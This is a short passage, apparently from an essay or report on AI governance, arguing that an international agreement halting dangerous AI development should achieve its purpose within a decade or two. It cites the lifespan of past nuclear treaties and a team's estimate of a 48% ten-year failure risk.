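Politics may end a halt before technology does. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the main US–Russian nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. It therefore argues that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. It also warns that chips and methods will keep improving, so a university department's computers might be able to train a dangerous model within a few decades. The AI 2040 team gives its own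 agreement a 48% risk of failing within ten years. If the yearly risk is constant, half of all such agreements would fail within about ten and a half years, not much longer than the seven years that the hidden chips allow.
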